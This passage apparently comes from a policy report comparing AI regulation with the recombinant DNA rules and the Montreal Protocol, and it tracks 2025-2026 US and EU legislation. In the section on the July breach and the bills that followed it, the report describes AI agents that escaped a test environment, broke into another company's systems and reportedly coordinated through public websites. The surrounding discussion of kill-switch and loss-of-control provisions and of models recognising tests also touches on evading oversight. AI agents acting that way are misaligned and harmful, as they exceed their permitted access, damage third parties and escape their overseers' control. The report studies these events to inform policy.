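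The events of March 1988 suggest that substitutes aren't the whole explanation. Early that month, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence didn't call for dramatic cuts. Then an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The prospects for substitutes can hardly have changed in those three weeks. But a company with no substitutes to sell would probably have disputed the panel's report for much longer.

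The two explanations are also connected, because regulation helped create the substitutes. A company that knew its customers had to give up CFCs by a fixed date had a reason to develop replacements. The technology panel was then able to report that CFCs could be replaced in more uses, which made the next cut easier to accept. Scientists needed the first limit to start this process, and it was weak enough for most producers to tolerate.

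### What made the rules revisable

The NIH guidelines and the Montreal Protocol differ in legal form, but they handled new findings in similar ways.

| | NIH guidelines, from 1978 | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| When experts review the rule | Whenever NIH publishes a proposal | At least every four years |
| Standing expert body | Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, with lay members | Three assessment panels |
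| Who decides | NIH director | The parties, by a two-thirds vote if necessary |
| What a change needs | 30 days' public notice and an open meeting | Six months' notice, no ratification |
| Direction of most changes | Looser | Stricter |

A scheduled review means researchers don't have to wait for a scandal or a sympathetic minister. In Kingdon's terms, it opens a small policy window on a known date. The standing body gives them somewhere to send results and a reason to stay involved. The simple procedure for revising the rules matters just as much, because a panel's report changes nothing if every revision needs a new treaty. AI laws have some of these features, but California's yearly review of its definitions lacks the simple revision procedure.

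Rules that are easy to revise can also work against researchers, because a government can weaken them just as easily. The NIH procedure's only safeguard against this was publicity. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that wanted weaker limits would have needed a large majority, including most rich countries and most poor ones.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Writers on AI safety have long looked to Asilomar for lessons. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, published Katja Grace's investigation of whether the conference was as successful as people say and what it could teach AI researchers. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her interviews with Berg and Baltimore. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) summarises the similarities she found, including the novelty of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning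 about them. The Future of Life Institute later held its own conference at Asilomar, which produced a set of AI principles. The institute then called for a temporary pause in AI research.

Blue and Hogan (2024) regard that imitation as part of the problem. The institute's meeting was by invitation only, like the original, and they argue that its principles repeated the original's faults in focus and process. RAND compared AI with genetic engineering and three other technologies because people were already using such analogies to justify particular rules. An analogy with Asilomar makes self-regulation by experts look like the natural first step.

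The pause worked in an unusual community of researchers, who were few in number, relied on one funder, and mostly had no product to sell yet. NIH could punish a laboratory by withholding a grant, but no funder has that power over a company that raises billions of dollars from investors. By the time Boyer had his own company, biologists were already looking for ways around the rules.

Safety evidence also accumulated differently for recombinant DNA than it does for AI. Thousands of laboratories used the same strain of *E. coli* for years, so each safe experiment was evidence about the next. A new AI model is a different system from its predecessor, so a million harmless conversations with the old model are weak evidence about what the new one can do, particularly if it can recognise a test.

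*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that scientific consensus, alternative technologies and money for poorer countries made cooperation on the ozone treaty possible. It adds that AI moves faster than climate change, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition. The second difference is smaller than it looks, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, while CFCs were in millions of fridges and factories. The lack of an alternative technology seems a more serious obstacle. Companies could sell fridges with a different coolant and customers barely noticed, but nobody can offer a model with all the useful abilities of the newest one and none of the dangerous ones. Good safeguards would be the closest substitute, and researchers could follow the technology panel's example by telling governments each year which safeguards have become practical.

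The lesson about scope is harder to apply. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) attributes the Protocol's success partly to its clearly defined scope, and recommends that international AI summits keep a core track on the safety and governance of advanced AI. It acknowledges that this could divide the field artificially. A clear scope helped negotiators in 1987, who could count tonnes of named chemicals. But because the treaty was about ozone, they also had no reason to object to HFCs, just as participants in a meeting about laboratory accidents had no reason to discuss weapons.

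AI's pace would also strain the Protocol's timetable. At the fourfold yearly growth Heim and Koessler reported, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow 256-fold between reviews four years apart. The International AI Safety Report already comes out more often than every four years, and its writers resemble an ozone assessment panel in independence and breadth. But no treaty obliges governments to meet after each edition and decide whether to change a limit.

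## Incidents, repeals and delays that reopen settled rules

Most AI rules have no set timetable for revision, unlike the Montreal Protocol, whose parties knew in advance when they would reconsider its limits. Governments still changed several AI rules in 2025 and 2026. A change of president ended one, missing standards delayed another, and an accident at a leading developer put half-forgotten proposals back on the agenda. Rules can therefore soften as well as harden, and the effort needed to undo a rule roughly indicates how firm it was.

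### How much work a reversal takes

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with dozens of his predecessor's other decisions. Three days later he ordered officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend or rewrite anything that conflicted with the new policy. Neither order required a vote in Congress or public comment.

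The duty that mattered most to AI developers, reporting on their models, ended immediately. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to collect quarterly reports on models above the compute threshold but never finalized it, so the new administration had no separate regulation to repeal.

Much of what agencies had started doing for themselves survived. The testing institute continued under its new name. The order had also led the White House budget office to make agencies appoint chief AI officers, list their uses of AI and take minimum precautions with risky ones. In April 2025 the office replaced those instructions with simpler ones that kept all three duties. After another rewrite, the plan to screen orders for synthetic DNA became the funding condition of November 2026.

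The idea of showing new models to the government returned in a softer form. On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance under the framework.

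The EU's reversal took much longer and achieved less. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed a delay for high-risk uses that November. Parliament and the Council had to agree, and by The National Law Review's dates the change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have started. Employers and banks that use AI to assess people gained 16 months, until December 2027. Makers of products such as medical devices gained a year, until August 2028.

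The Commission had first wanted the duties to start once standards were ready, and no later than those two dates. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, and it did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Researchers worried about extreme risks therefore lost nothing, while those who study discrimination in hiring had to wait longer for duties they had already won.

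Colorado's legislature went further than the EU. It passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it in a special session in 2025, and replaced it before it applied. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed the replacement, which relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center told Broadband Breakfast that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

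| Reversal | Who had to agree | Time taken | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked | The president | One day | Testing institute, rules for agencies' own AI, DNA screening plan |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law, replaced | Both chambers and the governor, twice | Two legislative sessions | Mainly duties to notify people |
| EU high-risk duties, postponed | Commission, Parliament and Council | About eight months from formal proposal | All the main duties, 12 to 16 months later |

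The order of the rows matches the cost-of-change scale in the first section. The timing of the reversals also shows that an adopted statute can be quite easy to reopen until it takes effect. Colorado and the EU changed their laws after adopting them but before the duties began, as did New York when it amended the RAISE Act. Before the duties begin, companies have spent little on compliance, so they gain from any delay. Pierson's explanation of path dependence requires people to have built something around a rule, and they build little around one that hasn't taken effect.

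The effort it took to change a rule is an imperfect measure of how hardened the rule was, because it also reflects how much people wanted the change. The measure also leaves out failed attempts, such as the proposed ban on state AI laws that the Senate voted against 99 to 1.

### The July breach and the September warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. The breach was the first widely known case of a developer losing control of its models in a way that harmed another company.

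OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might misbehave, published their own the same day. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. These reports were the best evidence on the incident, but members of Congress had introduced the two main federal bills five weeks earlier, so the reports can't have shaped the original texts. They did give officials better questions to ask. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI in September, and Blumenthal asked about reports that its agents had used public websites to coordinate.

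The political reaction peaked after Jacob Coxon announced in the second week of September that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. His former colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at over 10 percent. The response was broader than after earlier warnings by company staff, according to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Senator Ted Cruz, who had attacked RAND's work on the 2023 order, now pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".

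Neither Coxon nor Hubinger had published a new study that week. People took their warnings seriously because both worked at a leading company and Coxon was resigning from it. The July breach had probably also made the warnings easier to believe, but the two causes are hard to separate. The episode fits Weiss's idea of slow enlightenment better than the idea of a finding that changes a decision. Researchers had discussed for decades the possibility of AI systems that improve themselves, and on 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, used it to argue for a bill.

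Other politicians were unmoved. Trump called the claim that AI would take over the world a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal bill on frontier models, and most of its content predates the breach. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act for comment before introducing it, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) shows that this draft already included safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed organisations to check developers'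 compliance.

The drafters then split the draft into smaller bills to avoid sending one huge bill to as many as eight committees. The one on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act. Its text runs to dozens of pages and carries a drafting stamp from the morning of 22 July, a day after OpenAI's disclosure, which is too soon for it to have been written in response. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, nevertheless cited the breach as an argument for the bill when the sponsors announced it on 23 July.

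The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a safety framework in exactly the words that California and New York use, and has the same 10^26 threshold and measure of catastrophe. METR's 2023 proposal had thus passed through company policies and a state law into a federal bill, and legislators had reworded it along the way.

Some changes answer criticisms that researchers had made of earlier laws. These are the most important differences from California's SB 53.

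| Subject | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Content of a framework | The company decides | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements and reviews them every year |
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in a year | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside checks | Company describes any it uses | Yearly audit of compliance; for the largest developers, a licensed verifier also judges whether safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |
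| Stopping a model | No power to do so | Commerce can suspend it in an emergency |
| Updating the thresholds | New statute needed | Commerce can raise them by regulation, and must review them every two years |

The spending test would cover some of the companies that SB 53's revenue test misses, though a start-up with no sales would still not be covered. The minimum requirements would also make it harder for a company to weaken its framework, as Anthropic did in February.

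Like the Montreal Protocol, the bill requires regular reviews, but it strangely allows officials only to raise the compute threshold, not lower it. They must consider better algorithms, which let developers build dangerous models with less compute. Yet if a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations became as dangerous as today's largest ones, Commerce could not lower the threshold to cover it without a new act of Congress. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that the threshold should fall over time.

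The licensed verifiers have the clearest link to research. In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which companies choose among government-licensed private regulators. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach, says it developed the independent verification model. It praised the bill for licensing competing verifiers and letting them improve their methods instead of writing one testing method into law. Under the bill, a verifier loses its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete or if models it approved turn out to be badly protected.

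Bullock worried that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete by being lenient, and the same concern applies here. The bill addresses this by licensing only organisations independent of the industry and removing those whose judgements prove wrong. The threat of removal deters leniency only if failures come to light before they become catastrophic.

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would work faster than under Anthropic's leaked draft, which required a court's approval first. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could then demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Fathom still wanted the government to have milder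 tools to press a company to close a gap before a disaster was close.

Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the June draft. As a sponsor he had good reason to say so, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also judged the new version better in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), while still asking for further changes.

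### A kill switch that might have missed the breach

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability if a system could cause catastrophic harm (Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026)). SB 1047 had already contained a duty to keep a shutdown ability before California dropped it.

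Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) found a gap in the bill. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million from outside customers in the previous year. A reportable incident must also happen outside structured testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a test and used an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not have applied to the break-in that drew attention to it.

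The FRONTIER Act does better, though partly by luck. Like SB 53, it exempts deception that a test was designed to provoke, but it also lists "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident, with no exception for tests. The act doesn't define the phrase, so a developer could argue that agents which followed a test's instructions too far were never out of control. Legislators should have learned most from the July breach about incident reports on internal use. Trahan's November rewrite would expand those reports, according to Lau and colleagues.

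### California's auditors and the White House accord

On 9 September California's governor signed what Reuters described as the first state law setting rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products. Legislators had been considering the subject since early 2025, more than a year before the breach, in two bills. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and limited their conflicts of interest.

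The timing of the signature still helped the law. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, announced the company's support for it around the time the governor's office released its statement, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules the same day. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have required audits. Illinois had already passed a law requiring developers to hire auditors, a duty that means more when a state regulates the auditors. Researchers had argued for audits since Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 paper, and by 2026 companies were more willing to accept them.

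The federal government's main new instrument after the most serious incident so far was the White House accord of 29 September, which was softer than the reporting duty the government had revoked twenty months earlier. Trump signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly concerned with measures such as internal and external auditors, though it left room for future regulation. Outside auditors were another idea from the 2023 research, but a company that hires a lenient one breaks no law.

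Here is how the proposals of 2026 compare.

| Measure | Older than the breach? | Who wrote it | What research contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, in a draft of 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan, after outside comments | Much of the structure, mostly by way of state laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The idea was, in SB 1047 | Lieu and Moran | The general worry about losing control |
| California's auditor law | Yes, in bills from 2025 | State legislators | The case for outside audits |
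| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced in response to it | Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler | Little so far; asks a federal agency to find methods |
| White House accord | Its main idea was | White House and six companies | The idea of outside auditors, without enforcement |

Research influenced the text of several of these measures, but it did so before July. The incident and the September warnings mostly affected how urgently politicians wanted to act.

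### What Congress had done by December

Congress introduced far more AI bills than it voted on. The House Science Committee approved 11 bills from the Great American AI Act in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee. Obernolte hoped a package of the bills would get a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December.

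On 15 September Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on safeguards. That day Senator Kennedy also tried to pass a kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. He feared the mandate would cover ordinary software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for a program that checks prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay (News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). This was the evidence dilemma again, and Paul's objection was enough to block the bill.

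Gottheimer and Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November to make June's voluntary government reviews mandatory. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine a model before release. Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, so independent researchers would have a limited role. Also that autumn, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

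Meanwhile, Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reviving a bill they had first introduced in November 2023. Attention had taken nearly three years to return to the proposal, much as Kingdon would expect. Thune said the new version would address catastrophic risks.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. By then Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November. On 4 December AP reported no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law, or on whether federal rules should override state ones.

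The hearings that drew the most attention in early December concerned Nvidia's chief executive and the sale of advanced chips to China. Lawmakers from both parties were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. Attention to AI was at its peak, and the export proposal benefited first. Its supporters had the text ready and could attach it to a bill that was sure to advance, while supporters of the safety bills had only the text.

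### Is research or advocacy in short supply?

Events in 2026 bear on an argument among people who fund and do safety work about whether to fund more research or more advocacy. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington, made the case for advocacy in a series of LessWrong posts in 2025. He estimated that the field had three or more researchers for every advocate. He thought researchers had already produced more good proposals than anyone was turning into bills, so additional funding should go to people who draft legislation, meet staff and build public support.

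The opposing view is that credible research is what persuades officials. Leicht makes a version of this argument about biological risk, where he thinks advocates lost credibility by claiming more than the evidence supported. The view also draws on Kingdon's argument that attention comes and goes for reasons advocates barely control, so the useful preparation is to have a sound proposal ready.

Whether three researchers to one advocate is the wrong ratio depends on how much research matters relative to advocacy, which can't be learned by counting people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field of 100 people achieves R^a × A^(1−a), where R is the number of researchers, A the number of advocates, and a shows how much research matters. If research and advocacy matter equally (a = 0.5), 75 researchers and 25 advocates achieve 43.3, while an even split would achieve 50, or 15 percent more.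 If research matters three times as much (a = 0.75), three to one is the best ratio, and an even split would achieve 12 percent less.

The case for advocacy looks strong in Congress. By September members had proposed bills on audits, incident reports, shutdowns, liability and outright bans, but no frontier safety bill had received a floor vote. Another paper on audits would not have removed Rand Paul's objection or changed the president's mind. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, noted that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits, but those proposals still needed time on the calendar.

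But more advocates probably would not have supplied that attention. In 2026 it came from a security breach, a resignation and voters' anger about data centres, none of which a lobbying group arranged. Well-funded campaigns had mixed results that year, as the New York primary showed. Advocacy may matter more once an issue has attention. In early December, a new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. It is too early to judge the campaign.

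The details of the bills make a better case for research. The FRONTIER Act was usable within days of the breach because it reused tested wording and an approach to verification that specialists had worked on for years. The Stop Rogue AI Act, conceived in response to the breach, mostly delegates the problem. As WLRN describes it, a federal standards agency would have to work out how organisations can find their AI agents and keep them in check. Legislators presumably had no method to write down, and research on the subject was evidently scarce.

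The gap in the AI Kill Switch Act suggests a need for people who can do both research and advocacy, and the ratio of researchers to advocates doesn't measure that need. A researcher who understood how developers test models would have seen that exempting structured tests excluded the breach, and an advocate who knew the bill could have told Lieu's staff in time. People who can do both jobs are hard to classify. LawAI's lawyers publish research and criticise draft bills, and Fathom promotes a model of regulation that it says it developed. If Green-Lowe counts such people as researchers, the shortage of advocates is smaller than the ratio suggests.

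Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan's planned rewrite would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. An auditor would have to measure how much of a model's development people had directed, and there is no standard way to do that yet.
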